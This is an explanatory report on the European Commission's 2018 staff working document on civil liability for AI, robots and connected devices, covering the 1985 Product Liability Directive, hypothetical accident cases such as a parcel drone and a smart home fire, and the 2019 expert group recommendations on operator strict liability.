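# The European Commission's 2018 staff working document on liability for emerging digital technologies (SWD(2018) 137)

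## European liability law before 2018 and why the Commission reviewed it

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, published *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (SWD(2018) 137) on 25 April 2018. This staff working document addresses who has to pay under civil law when artificial intelligence (AI), a robot or a connected device injures someone or damages their property. It uses "emerging digital technologies" to cover AI, advanced robotics, autonomous systems and the Internet of Things. The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects, such as thermostats and smoke detectors, that collect data and exchange it over the internet.

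The Commission's departments write staff working documents, which do not bind courts or governments. The introduction to this one says that the views in it "do not constitute political commitments" by the Commission. The Commission made its political statement in the Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" (COM(2018) 237), which set out a common policy response to AI, including legal questions. The staff document accompanied the Communication and supplied the liability analysis. It describes its aim as a first mapping of the problems, intended as a starting point for an expert group that the Commission was setting up that spring.

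Most of the document concerns extra-contractual liability, the duty to compensate for harm that arises outside a contract. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot, for example, has no contract with the company that built the robot or the company that runs it. In 2018, she would have had to base any claim on the EU's 1985 directive on defective products or on the general liability law of the country concerned. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own statutes. General liability law differed from one member state to the next.

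### Safety rules and liability rules

Product safety law applies before anyone gets hurt and is separate from liability law, which determines who bears the cost of an accident. Under the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), which covers robots, or the Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU), a manufacturer must ensure that a product meets essential health and safety requirements before selling it, and must keep the technical documentation. In some cases, an outside body must check that the product complies. The General Product Safety Directive (2001/95/EC) covers consumer products and risks that the more specific laws do not cover.

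According to the European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (7 May 2018), a report on the 1985 liability rules, the level of safety that product safety law requires is also the level that an injured person may expect when she sues. Compliance does not automatically protect a producer, though. Under the 1985 rules, it releases him from liability only if the defect is due to compliance with mandatory regulations, meaning that obeying the law made the product unsafe.

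### The 1985 Directive

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive, was meant to support trade and competition as well as protect consumers. According to its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, differences between national rules on producers' liability distorted competition, hindered trade in goods and left consumers better protected in some countries than in others. The recitals also describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

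Article 1 reads in full: "The producer shall be liable for damage caused by a defect in his product." This is strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, so a producer who took every reasonable precaution can still have to pay. Much of the rest of the Directive defines "producer", "damage", "defect" and "product".

The term *producer* covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a component, the producer of a raw material, any company that presents itself as the producer by putting its name or trade mark on the goods, and any business that imports the product into the Community. If the producer cannot be identified, each supplier is treated as the producer unless it tells the victim, within a reasonable time, who the producer or its own supplier was. If several of these parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from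 any one of them, and they can divide the amount among themselves afterwards.

A *product* is any movable item, even one built into another item or a building. The definition expressly includes electricity. The original text excluded unprocessed farm produce and game, but a 1999 amendment added them. The definition does not mention software, an omission that *Liability for emerging digital technologies* discusses.

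Under Article 4, the victim must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". Courts assess this by what the public at large may expect, rather than what the particular buyer hoped for. They consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when the product was put into circulation. A product does not become defective merely because a better one comes out later.

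How hard it is to prove a defect depends a good deal on the court. In its May 2018 report, the European Commission describes a motorcyclist who was severely injured when the front brakes of his two-year-old, well-maintained motorcycle seized without warning. He won, and won again on appeal, without identifying a specific design or manufacturing fault. It was enough that the brakes were defective at the relevant time and that this caused the accident; other motorcycles of the same type did not have the problem. In another case, a driver swerved off the road and his side airbag went off, hitting his neck and causing a stroke. Two courts rejected his claim, a higher court overturned their decisions, and the parties eventually settled.

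The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has also eased the burden of proof in some cases. Where conclusive scientific proof is missing, national courts may infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence. The Court has also accepted that a product from a series with a potential defect may count as defective without an examination of the individual item. Still, according to the Commission's report, proving the causal link is the hardest obstacle to compensation. Consumer organisations complained that victims have to pay upfront for the evidence and know far less about the product than its maker does. The Court's four judgments on the Directive between 2011 and 2017 all concerned medical devices or medicines, so it was unclear how far the same reasoning would help someone injured by a robot.

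Under the Directive, *damage* means death, personal injury, and harm to property other than the defective product itself. The property must be of a type ordinarily intended for private use, and the victim must mainly have used it that way. If a faulty appliance starts a fire, the Directive therefore covers damage to a family home but not to a factory's machines. Property damage is also subject to a threshold of 500 euros (500 ECU in the original text), which the Council included to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The recitals describe the threshold as a deduction, so on that reading a victim with 800 euros of property damage recovers 300. National law still governs compensation for pain and suffering.

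The producer can escape liability by proving a defence, for example that he never put the product into circulation or that the defect probably arose afterwards. The most disputed is the development risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time he put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect. It makes the injured person, rather than the producer, bear the loss from unknowable dangers. The Council evidently had doubts about this defence, because it let member states drop it. By 2018 five had done so at least in part: Finland and Luxembourg for all sectors, Hungary for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products of the human body.

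The victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights expire ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, and a contract cannot end them earlier.

### Why a service provider is not a producer

Many machines harm people while a business is using them to provide a service. In *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Thomas Dutrueux* (2011), case C-495/10, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the 1985 Directive covers that business. In October 2000 Thomas Dutrueux, then 13, was burned during surgery at Besançon's university hospital because a heated mattress had a defective temperature control. Under French law, public hospitals must pay for injuries from failed equipment even when they are not at fault, and a court in Besançon ordered the hospital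 to pay 9,000 euros to Dutrueux and 5,974.99 euros to the sickness insurance fund. The hospital appealed, arguing that the 1985 Directive put liability on the manufacturer alone once the manufacturer was known.

The Court rejected this argument. It held that the Directive lists exhaustively who is liable under it, and that the list covers those who take part in making and marketing a product. A hospital that treats a patient with a mattress it has bought does not take part in either. The hospital was also not a supplier, because it had not supplied the mattress to the boy for his own use. Its liability therefore lay outside the Directive, and France could set its own rule as long as the victim and the hospital both kept the right to pursue the producer. The hospital's claim against the producer is called redress, a claim by someone who has compensated the victim against another person responsible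 for the harm.

Under the ruling, the Directive gives the pedestrian a claim against the delivery robot's maker but not against a delivery company that merely uses the robot. Her rights against that company depend on the country.

### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability in national law

The 1985 Directive still allows claims under national rules on other legal grounds, such as fault. In the staff working document, the European Commission illustrates these rules mainly with examples from the German, Austrian, Italian and Hungarian codes, and cautions that the sample is small and not representative.

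In most countries, liability is based on fault by default. The victim must prove that the defendant acted wrongly, or wrongly failed to act, either intentionally or through negligence. This works badly when the defendant holds the evidence of carelessness, and legislatures have made two kinds of exception.

The milder approach is to presume fault. This shifts the burden of proof to the person sued, who is liable unless he shows that he was careful. If a building causes damage, its owner or possessor avoids liability by proving that he took appropriate care to prevent it. An employer is liable for an employee's acts unless he selected and managed the employee with care. Parents, guardians and teachers are liable for harm caused by a child unless they could not have prevented it. The document justifies presuming fault on the grounds that the ordinary rule would leave the victim at a disadvantage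 and that the two sides often have unequal information. For example, a passer-by does not know when the owner last inspected the masonry, and an outsider cannot see how a firm supervises its staff or how parents supervise their children.

Strict liability goes further, because the defendant cannot avoid it by proving that he took care. In most countries the victim has to prove only the damage and the causal link. Under some versions the defendant cannot escape liability at all, or can do so only if the damage resulted from an exceptional event that he could not have avoided. Strict liability applies to animals because they are unpredictable, and it falls on the person responsible for supervising the animal because he is normally the one who can take precautions. It applies to motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants because they are dangerous and the operator, driver or owner both created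 the risk and benefits from the activity.

"Strict" liability therefore covers two rather different positions. In both, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Someone injured by a falling aircraft also does not have to explain why it fell, but someone suing a manufacturer under the 1985 Directive must still prove that the product was defective, which may take most of the effort in bringing the claim if the product is a complicated machine.

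Countries also differ on when they presume fault and when they impose strict liability. In the document's examples, employers are presumed at fault under the German code and strictly liable under the Italian code. General rules on dangerous activities presume fault in Italy and impose strict liability in Hungary. If courts in both countries treated running an autonomous machine as a dangerous activity, an operator who had taken every proper precaution could avoid liability in Italy but be held liable in Hungary on the same facts. None of the rules in the sample was written for AI, and the document offers them as precedents to consider.

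### The road to April 2018

The Commission's interest in liability grew out of its plans for the digital market. Its Digital Single Market Strategy of May 2015 stressed that companies needed legal certainty before they would roll out the Internet of Things, but did not link this need to any particular liability rule.

The European Commission first raised specific doubts about the 1985 Directive on 10 January 2017, in the Communication "Building a European Data Economy". It gave three reasons why the Directive might be hard to apply to connected and autonomous systems: many interdependent suppliers contribute to one device, it can be unclear whether the device is a product or a service, and the device acts autonomously. The Commission suggested either leaving the law unchanged, perhaps with some guidance, or placing liability on whoever creates a major risk for others or whoever is best placed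 to reduce it. A voluntary or compulsory insurance scheme could accompany either form of liability. The Commission asked the public for views and had already begun evaluating the Directive.

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Parliament cannot propose such legislation itself, and its request did not oblige the Commission to act. Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate whether strict liability or a "risk management" approach, which looks to the person able to minimise the risk, would work better. Whichever the Commission chose, the new law should not limit compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent had caused it.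 Parliament also recommended compulsory insurance, with a fund for cases that no insurance covers.

The resolution is best remembered for "electronic persons", a possible legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots themselves responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. This was the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to study, and a long-term one. Parliament also insisted in the resolution that, at least for the present, a human must be responsible.

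Parliament's resolution understates the scope of the 1985 Directive in one recital, which says that the Directive can cover only a robot's *manufacturing* defects. Nothing in the Directive supports so narrow a reading. The test in Article 6 is expected safety, whatever the origin of the flaw, and one of the defences in Article 7 expressly refers to defects in a product's design. The resolution's concern about robots that learn from their own experience after sale and behave in unforeseen ways is better founded. A victim may struggle to show that such a robot was defective when it left the factory, or that anyone did anything wrong afterwards.

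The Commission's next step, its *Mid-Term Review on the implementation of the Digital Single Market Strategy* of 10 May 2017, was more cautious. The Commission undertook to consider whether the law needed adapting to robotics, AI and 3D printing, "especially from the angle of civil law liability". It would take account of the evaluations of the 1985 Directive and the Machinery Directive, and look further at whether to define principles on who is liable for damage from data-intensive products, but it did not promise a proposal.

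Politicians in the member states also pressed for change. The justice ministers of the German federal states met on 21 and 22 June 2017, and their conference, the Justizministerkonferenz, called in *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2017) for a fundamental debate on whether existing civil law let citizens and businesses deal with digitalisation adequately and with legal certainty. According to the staff working document, the ministers wanted legislative action on extra-contractual liability for the operation of autonomous systems, at EU level if necessary. Some governments were already acting on autonomous cars. Germany had amended its road traffic law to allow them with a human driver ready to take over, Sweden had passed legislation on testing them, and the British government had proposed changes to insurance law. For the Commission, this raised the prospect of diverging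 national rules, the same problem that had led to the 1985 Directive.

There was little record of victims going uncompensated. The external study for the Commission's evaluation identified 798 product liability claims between 2000 and 2016, which is probably an undercount. It found only one court case that was specifically about an emerging digital technology, a Bulgarian dispute over a data storage unit. So few cases could mean that the existing rules were adequate, or that few of the products were on the market yet. The Commission's departments could not tell which from the case law, and their April 2018 document analysed hypothetical accidents instead.

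## What the April 2018 document found

The European Commission based its analysis on four characteristics of emerging digital technologies: complexity, autonomy, dependence on data, and openness to software changes after sale. It was concerned that each characteristic can prevent a victim from proving something that liability law requires. It did not consider products with these characteristics inherently less safe than traditional ones.

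Complexity mainly makes causation harder to prove. A connected device combines hardware, software, data, data services and an internet connection, and each may come from a different company. When the device fails, the victim may be unable to tell which part caused the harm, and therefore whom to sue. The maker of a finished product is liable for all its parts, including those it bought from other companies, but that rule helps less when the buyer puts the system together at home.

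Autonomy makes both defect and fault harder to prove. A machine that learns from its surroundings may do something that neither its manufacturer nor its owner expected, even if both took proper care. In 2018 it was unclear whether such behaviour counted as a defect. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018), a second staff working document, published on 7 May, gives an argument for each side. Robots are supposed to act independently, so not everything unforeseen is a defect, but people also use them for particular tasks and expect them to perform those safely.

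It is unclear whether data counts as a "product" under the 1985 Directive. Wrong or missing data can make a sound machine dangerous, but a company that supplies data may be providing a service, which the Directive does not cover. Software can also be altered after sale by the producer, a component maker or an unrelated company, and an update that closes a security hole may add features and new risks. A producer escapes liability if the defect probably arose after he put the product into circulation, so a faulty update may give him a defence. It may also be unclear who counts as the producer of the altered device.

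### The parcel drone

The Commission examined how the law would apply in four situations: a parcel drone, a self-driving car, a smart home and a cyberattack. Because it lacked court decisions to draw on, it relied on hypothetical facts, "inevitable assumptions and theoretical considerations" and a small sample of national laws, and did not apply any particular country's law. A real victim's position could therefore differ considerably from the one it described.

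In the first case, a drone without a pilot is carrying a parcel from a seller's warehouse to a customer's home when it falls, hits another aircraft or drops the parcel, injuring someone or damaging property. The Commission thought it reasonable to treat the drone as an aircraft. In most member states, the operator would then be strictly liable, so the victim would have to prove only that the drone caused the damage. The operator is whoever controls the drone's overall use, even if nobody steers it.

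Her other claims are harder. She could sue the operator for fault if, for example, it flew the drone in dangerous weather or skipped maintenance. She could also sue the manufacturer under the 1985 Directive, but she would have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the damage, when the cause might have been the weather or a hacker. If the operator pays, it can seek redress from the manufacturer or from a supplier, such as a provider of mapping or weather data. The Commission noted that some member states might not have strict liability for aircraft operators. A victim there would have only the harder claims.

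A drone crash in the United Kingdom in June 2017 shows how strict liability can help injured people. The drone flew into a crane because the crane went up after the drone's data had been programmed. The Commission's account gives no indication that the drone malfunctioned. A bystander hurt by the wreckage would have had trouble proving a defect, but could have succeeded against a strictly liable operator without proving one.

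The choice of defendant also affects how much the victim recovers. Suppose a drone falls because of a defective motor, causing 1,200 euros of damage to a family's greenhouse and 9,000 euros of damage to a florist's delivery van. Under the 1985 Directive, the florist recovers nothing from the drone's manufacturer because the van is business property. The family's award depends on where they live. According to the European Commission, countries including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain deduct 500 euros from the compensation, so the family would receive 700. Other countries treat 500 euros as a threshold and award the full 1,200 because the damage exceeds it. If the damage to the greenhouse were 450 euros, the family would get nothing under either approach. A strict claim against the operator under national aviation law would avoid both restrictions, so the family and the florist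 could together recover 10,200 euros, subject to any limits in that law.

Courts applied the private-use requirement less strictly than the Directive's text suggests. The Commission's evaluation identified at least 150 claims that succeeded although the damaged item was in professional use, mostly in Austria, Denmark and France. Only 23 failed for that reason. The Court of Justice had confirmed that national law may compensate damage to professional property. The 500 euro rule seems to have mattered more. According to the Commission's information, four out of five people with a possible claim did not pursue it because the damage was too small.

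### The self-driving car

Someone hit by a self-driving car is better placed than any of the other victims. In practically every member state, the driver or the holder of the vehicle (roughly, the person who keeps it) is liable for the damage it causes. The driver's liability may depend on fault, which some countries presume, but the holder's is typically strict, so the victim does not need to know whether human error, a faulty sensor or a software error caused the accident.

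The victim can also count on being paid, because the Motor Insurance Directive (2009/103/EC) requires insurance for the use of vehicles and gives victims a direct claim against the insurer. If the car was defective, national law may let the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer, but the insurer then has to prove the defect. The victim can also sue the manufacturer under the 1985 Directive, but would rarely have a reason to.

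This protection helps a driver much less when his own car injures him, because the claim would normally be against him. He has to claim against the manufacturer or another road user instead. The most serious problem with the European Commission's discussion of cars concerns drivers in this position.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

The Commission described three accidents in the United States. In one, in February 2016, a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California at 2 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted fault and changed its software. In another, in March 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Commission did not yet know the cause when it published the document the following month.

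The third accident happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a system that controls speed and steering but needs the driver's constant attention. The car went under the trailer and its driver died. According to the Commission, "the competent authority" concluded that no specific defect in Autopilot had caused the crash, and "thus Tesla was not found responsible for the accident".

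Two US agencies investigated, and neither reached that conclusion. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, came closest. Its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic brakes. The brakes were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to stop for vehicles crossing the road. But NHTSA added that closing the case was not "a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists".

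The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, was more critical. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on automation. Autopilot's operational design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The Commission mentioned that the car's method of checking the driver's attention was ineffective, but left out the finding that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

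Neither agency was deciding whether Tesla owed anyone compensation. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A European court would have had to decide whether the car was as safe as people were entitled to expect, given how Tesla presented it and how drivers could reasonably be expected to use it. That is a different test, and a system can fail it even if it works exactly as its engineers intended.

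A later NHTSA investigation further weakened the Commission's account. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were, in some circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled every vehicle equipped with Autopilot. This does not prove that the car in Florida was defective under European law, but it makes the crash a poor example of an accident without a defect.

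### The smart home

In the third case, a homeowner has a smoke detector from one manufacturer, a thermostat from another, and an application that analyses data from both devices and sends them commands. The application switches off the detector to save energy. A fire breaks out, nobody alerts the fire brigade, and the fire destroys the house and damages the neighbour's.

The homeowner could argue that the detector did not conform to the sales contract, because its design should not have allowed another company's application to switch it off. The application's provider would generally be liable under its own contract for the harmful decision. The homeowner also has a claim under the 1985 Directive against the manufacturer of the detector or the thermostat, but he must show, in the European Commission's words, "which part of the smart home ecosystem was not working properly". A broken detector,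 faulty data processing or a failed internet connection could all have left the detector silent. A detector that switches off when it receives a valid command has arguably worked as intended, and the application that sent the command may not count as a product.

The neighbour is even worse off because she has no contract with any of these companies. She can sue a manufacturer under the Directive, but she faces the same problem of proof. She can also sue the homeowner under national law, but she will generally have to show that he did something wrong, and installing an application sold to him for that purpose does not seem careless.

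A pedestrian hit by a car is much better protected than the neighbour, because she benefits from both strict liability and insurance. She has a defendant who must pay regardless of what went wrong inside the vehicle, and an insurer with the money to do so. The insurer and the manufacturer can work out the technical cause after she has been paid. No comparable rule makes anyone strictly liable for running a smart home, and EU law does not require the homeowner to insure it. If he has fire insurance, the insurer will probably pay and take over his claims, but the Commission expected it to have much the same difficulty finding the cause. A neighbour without insurance has to find the cause herself before anyone pays.

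### The cyberattack

In the last case, someone exploits poor security to take control of a connected device and changes how it works, or uses it to reach other devices in the home. The attacker is liable, but most attackers are anonymous, so the victim will probably never find them and has to look for another defendant.

The Commission used two real attacks as illustrations. WannaCry, a program that locks computer files and demands a ransom, spread through Windows computers running outdated software. In October 2016, a network of hijacked devices called Mirai flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn's servers direct internet users to websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites that relied on them became unreachable. The Commission counted users who failed to install an available security patch and the vendor that supplied the insecure code among the possible defendants after such an attack.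 It could not say how the law would divide liability between them, if it imposed any. Vendors' standard terms often contain no promises about security and try to exclude liability, although a court may strike out such an exclusion in a case of gross negligence.

The definition of a defect is an obstacle to claims under the 1985 Directive. The Commission asked whether a product is defective just because nobody can update it, and whether the safety that people are entitled to expect includes security against attack. It also thought a producer might use the development risk defence by arguing that no vulnerability had been discovered when the product went on sale. That seems too generous. The defence covers only undiscoverable defects, so a producer who failed to look for a well-known type of flaw should not benefit from it.

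Much of the harm would fall outside the Directive in any case. WannaCry and Mirai led to lost data, idle systems, lost productivity and damaged reputations, whereas the Directive covers injury and damage to private property. In the evaluation's one digital case, from Bulgaria, the owner of a defective external hard disk claimed about 800 euros for the information lost from it. The claim failed because he could not prove that the information had been on the disk before the defect occurred or what its loss had cost him.

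### Doubts about the 1985 Directive

The European Commission nevertheless concluded that the 1985 Directive remained adequate "to some extent" for the technology of the time. The Directive had coped with three decades of change and already covered products with built-in software. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament*, published in May 2018, used less guarded wording, calling the Directive "an adequate tool" whose main concepts needed clarification.

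The most obvious problem was what counts as a product. Software already in a device when the producer sells it is part of the device, but the status of software the user downloads later was uncertain. According to the European Commission's evaluation, nine member states had extra-contractual liability specifically for defects in software or services, and 18 did not. When services were sold together with a product, Finland and Luxembourg treated the bundle as a product, but Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did not.

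The Commission questioned how far a producer still controls a device that other companies or the user can change. On defects, it noted that it can be hard to tell whether a product or something connected to it caused the harm. Some of those it consulted wanted the definition of damage to cover invasions of privacy and purely economic losses, such as lost income without any injury or property damage. Others questioned whether the private-use rule still made sense for phones and connected devices that people use both at home and at work.

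Critics also objected to the exemptions, above all the development risk defence. The evaluation suggests that the exemptions mattered less than the burden of proof. Among the rejected claims in the evaluation, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and another 21% because they could not prove its link to the damage. The producer's exemptions together accounted for about 10%, including 4% for the development risk defence. But the Commission pointed out that the defence could become more important if victims found it easier to prove their cases.

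### The evaluation behind the verdict

The evaluation, the Directive's first, covered 28 member states from 2000 to 2016. It assessed whether the Directive was effective, efficient, consistent with other EU law, still relevant, and more useful than national rules alone. For the underlying study, the consultancy Technopolis reviewed legislation, academic literature and court cases, and consulted businesses, consumers, insurers and public authorities.

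The European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation* (2018), a summary of the responses, reports 657 participants: 113 answered a public questionnaire, 26 a targeted survey and 457 a telephone survey, and 61 gave interviews. The telephone survey was open only to producers, importers and suppliers. Together with the businesses that took part in other ways, they made up nearly four fifths of all participants, while consumers and their associations made up about a tenth. The targeted survey was sent to more than 400 people and organisations, but no insurer or court expert replied.

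Because of this imbalance, each group's views are more informative than the overall totals. In the public questionnaire, 28 of 40 producers wanted to keep the development risk defence, and 28 of 48 consumers did not. Twenty-six consumers and 10 producers thought the Directive needed adapting for products that were difficult to fit under it, while 19 producers did not know. Almost all consumer associations named the burden of proof as the most frequent obstacle to compensation, but most businesses thought that removing this burden would make the Directive unfair.

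Consumers and businesses were closer on some other points. Most businesses already regarded apps and other separately supplied software as products, a view that went well beyond the Directive's text. About 63% of businesses and more than half of consumer associations found the distinction between private and professional use inadequate, while almost all insurers' associations wanted to keep it. Most consumers wanted the Directive to cover services, but more than half of businesses did not.

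The European Commission acknowledged that its data were weak. National databases were incomplete, out-of-court settlements were often confidential, and too few people replied for a reliable estimate of costs and benefits. The Commission said it could not draw sufficiently robust conclusions about apps, connected objects and autonomous systems. The finding that the Directive was adequate therefore rested mostly on experience with ordinary products. Business associations argued that it was too early to change the law for machines that were not yet on the market, and most member states wanted firm evidence of shortcomings before amending the Directive.

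## The expert group's work, 2018 to 2019

The European Commission invited outside experts to apply to an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies on 9 March 2018, nearly seven weeks before it published the staff working document. Applications closed on 30 April, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers. The document came out five days before that deadline and set the agenda for the group's future members.

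The group had two parts. The Product Liability formation advised on the 1985 Directive and took up the document's questions about products, producers, defects and exemptions. Its members came from national governments, industry, consumer organisations, civil society and universities. The New Technologies formation examined liability law as a whole and consisted only of independent academics and practitioners. The European Commission promised that by mid-2019 it would produce guidance on the 1985 Directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules for AI, the Internet of Things and robotics.

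### The missing guidance

The Product Liability formation first met on 8 June 2018. A lawyer who took part describes the discussion in Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*. Members discussed who should be liable when a 3D-printed product injures someone: the person or business that printed it, the maker or importer of the printer, or the supplier of the design. Some suggested joint liability along the supply chain. Members also debated who should bear the risk of defects that nobody could have foreseen, whether to ease the burden of proof, and whether the Directive should cover purely economic loss and harm to personal data or privacy. For medicines, they discussed extending the ten-year limit on claims to 20 years.

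The formation met four times in its first year. According to a 2019 article on JD Supra by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission drafted two papers from these discussions. The first, a "preliminary concept paper" for the guidance, covered the Directive's main concepts, including product, defect, causation and the producer's defences. The Commission revised it several times in response to members' comments. The second summarised the issues on which members could not reach a consensus and which the guidance would not cover. Hogan Lovells still expected the final guidance by mid-2019.

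The Commission appears never to have issued the guidance, since its 2022 impact assessment on revising the Directive still discussed guidance as something it could adopt. The Commission thought guidance could usefully summarise the Court of Justice's rulings on proof, but could not change the 500 euro rule or the time limits, or guarantee victims access to the evidence they needed. The Freshfields lawyer had made much the same point in 2018, saying that changing the burden of proof or the ten-year limit would take new legislation. The Commission did not publish its wider report on AI, the Internet of Things and robotics until 2020.

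### The New Technologies formation

The New Technologies formation had 16 members, with the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid as observers from the other formation. It first met in June 2018 and held nine more meetings up to May 2019. It studied autonomous cars, smart homes, drones, healthcare applications, blockchain, and algorithms that make decisions in finance and other sectors, with help from technical experts. The Commission let it recommend changes that went beyond existing laws, but only on extra-contractual liability.

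The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019. The report presents the group's conclusions as 34 numbered findings, with reasons and examples. The group found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that the outcome could be unfair or the lawsuit too expensive. Three members, Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Christiane Wendehorst, later worked on two further studies for the Commission. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues published those studies in one volume with the 2019 report.

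### Strict liability for operators

In section 4.2 of the staff document, the European Commission called the choice between fault and strict liability for AI a "fundamental question". Under a rule like the one for buildings, a robot's owner could avoid liability by showing that he had used the robot properly, followed the producer's instructions and installed updates. But an autonomous robot might cause harm anyway, and the Commission asked what the owner could have done to prevent it.

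The New Technologies formation wanted to keep both fault-based and strict liability. In finding 9, it recommended strict liability for technologies that, for example, operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, judged by how often harm might occur and how severe it might be. A technology's novelty alone did not justify strict liability. For the time being, the formation mainly had in mind vehicles, drones and robots above a certain weight and speed, moving in places where they could hit someone. In one of its examples, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory because its sensors malfunction, and it runs into a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone was careless. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have the same right against the delivery company, whichever country she was in.

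Strict liability would fall on the operator, the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. The formation preferred this term to "owner" or "keeper" because a machine can have two operators. The owner of a self-driving car, who decides when and where it goes, is its frontend operator. The company that continuously updates the software and maps and decides when the car needs maintenance is its backend operator. Under finding 11, whichever operator has more control over the risk should be strictly liable. To avoid uncertainty, the formation wanted legislatures to specify which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, for example, they could choose the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

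People using less dangerous technology would be liable only if they were at fault, but finding 16 would require them to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it.

The Commission had also suggested that, if the law made operators or producers liable for cyberattacks, it might have to give them a defence when they had taken all proper care. By contrast, the formation recommended reconsidering existing defences to strict liability (finding 12), and warned that excluding liability when a third party intervenes could be a problem if the third party is a hacker.

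In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) object that the formation's test does not specify how severe or frequent the harm has to be, so an operator might not learn which kind of liability applied until a court ruled on an accident. Bertolini and Episcopo also reject the emphasis on public places and movement, because a smart home application can burn down a house with guests inside, and diagnostic software can do serious harm without moving.

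Legislation could remove much of the uncertainty by listing the technologies subject to strict liability. Bertolini and Episcopo reply that a list would make the general test superfluous, but a legislature would still need a criterion for choosing what to list. Their objection about private places is stronger. The formation left out surgical and factory robots partly because few people are exposed to them. Those people already have other protection, such as a contract or workers' compensation, but the neighbour in the Commission's smart home case has neither.

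### Producers and unforeseeable defects

The New Technologies formation went further on producer liability than the Product Liability formation could agree to go. It recommended treating digital products like physical ones (finding 13) and holding producers liable for defects that arise after sale, as long as they still control the updates (finding 14). Producers could then no longer rely on a faulty update as a defence, or on their failure to supply an update they were obliged to provide.

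Finding 14 also states that the development risk defence "should not apply" at all, but the reasons given for this support removing it only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The maker of a robot that keeps learning after sale could not use the defence under either version, because he knows that the robot may behave in ways he cannot foresee. Under the narrower version, the defence might still be available to the maker of a connected thermostat whose plastic casing turns out to be toxic in a way that no scientist could have known.

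Bertolini and Episcopo complain that operator liability would add defendants without explaining how their liability relates to the producer's. After a self-driving car crash, the victim might face a producer, a backend operator, an owner and a driver. They would prefer the law to name one party for the victim to sue. That party could insure the risk and pass on the cost through prices. The formation let claims overlap (finding 6) to give victims more than one way to get compensation. This helps only if the victim can tell whom to sue, and under finding 11 she might first have to work out which of two operators had more control.

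### Robots as helpers, but not as persons

The Commission had asked whether the rules for guardians or for animals could serve as a model for AI, since autonomous machines can also be unpredictable. The formation chose human helpers as its model instead. Under finding 18, someone who uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be liable for it to the same extent as for the human. If an unforeseeable malfunction in a surgical robot injures a patient, the hospital should be as liable as if a surgeon it employed had made a comparable mistake.

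The formation thought the hospital should be liable in this example "in any case", even if it had taken every precaution. But finding 18 leaves each country's rules on liability for helpers unchanged. The German code only presumes an employer's fault, so if the patient sued in tort, a German hospital could presumably avoid liability by showing it had taken care with its robot.

Liability for a helper usually requires the helper to have done something wrong, so a court applying this rule to a machine needs a standard for the machine's performance. The members discussed the standard at length without reaching a final conclusion. In finding 19, they found it most convincing to use the human standard until machines become better than people at preventing harm, and then to compare the machine with other available technology. A surgical robot clearly falls short if its cut is twice as long as a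 surgeon's would have been. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots', the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, much as it would with an X-ray machine.

The formation rejected the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" for liability purposes (finding 8). If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, someone would have to buy its insurance or give it assets so that it could pay compensation. Victims would seek the money from whoever benefited from the car if those assets were too small, and the car's legal status would be a formality if they were large enough.

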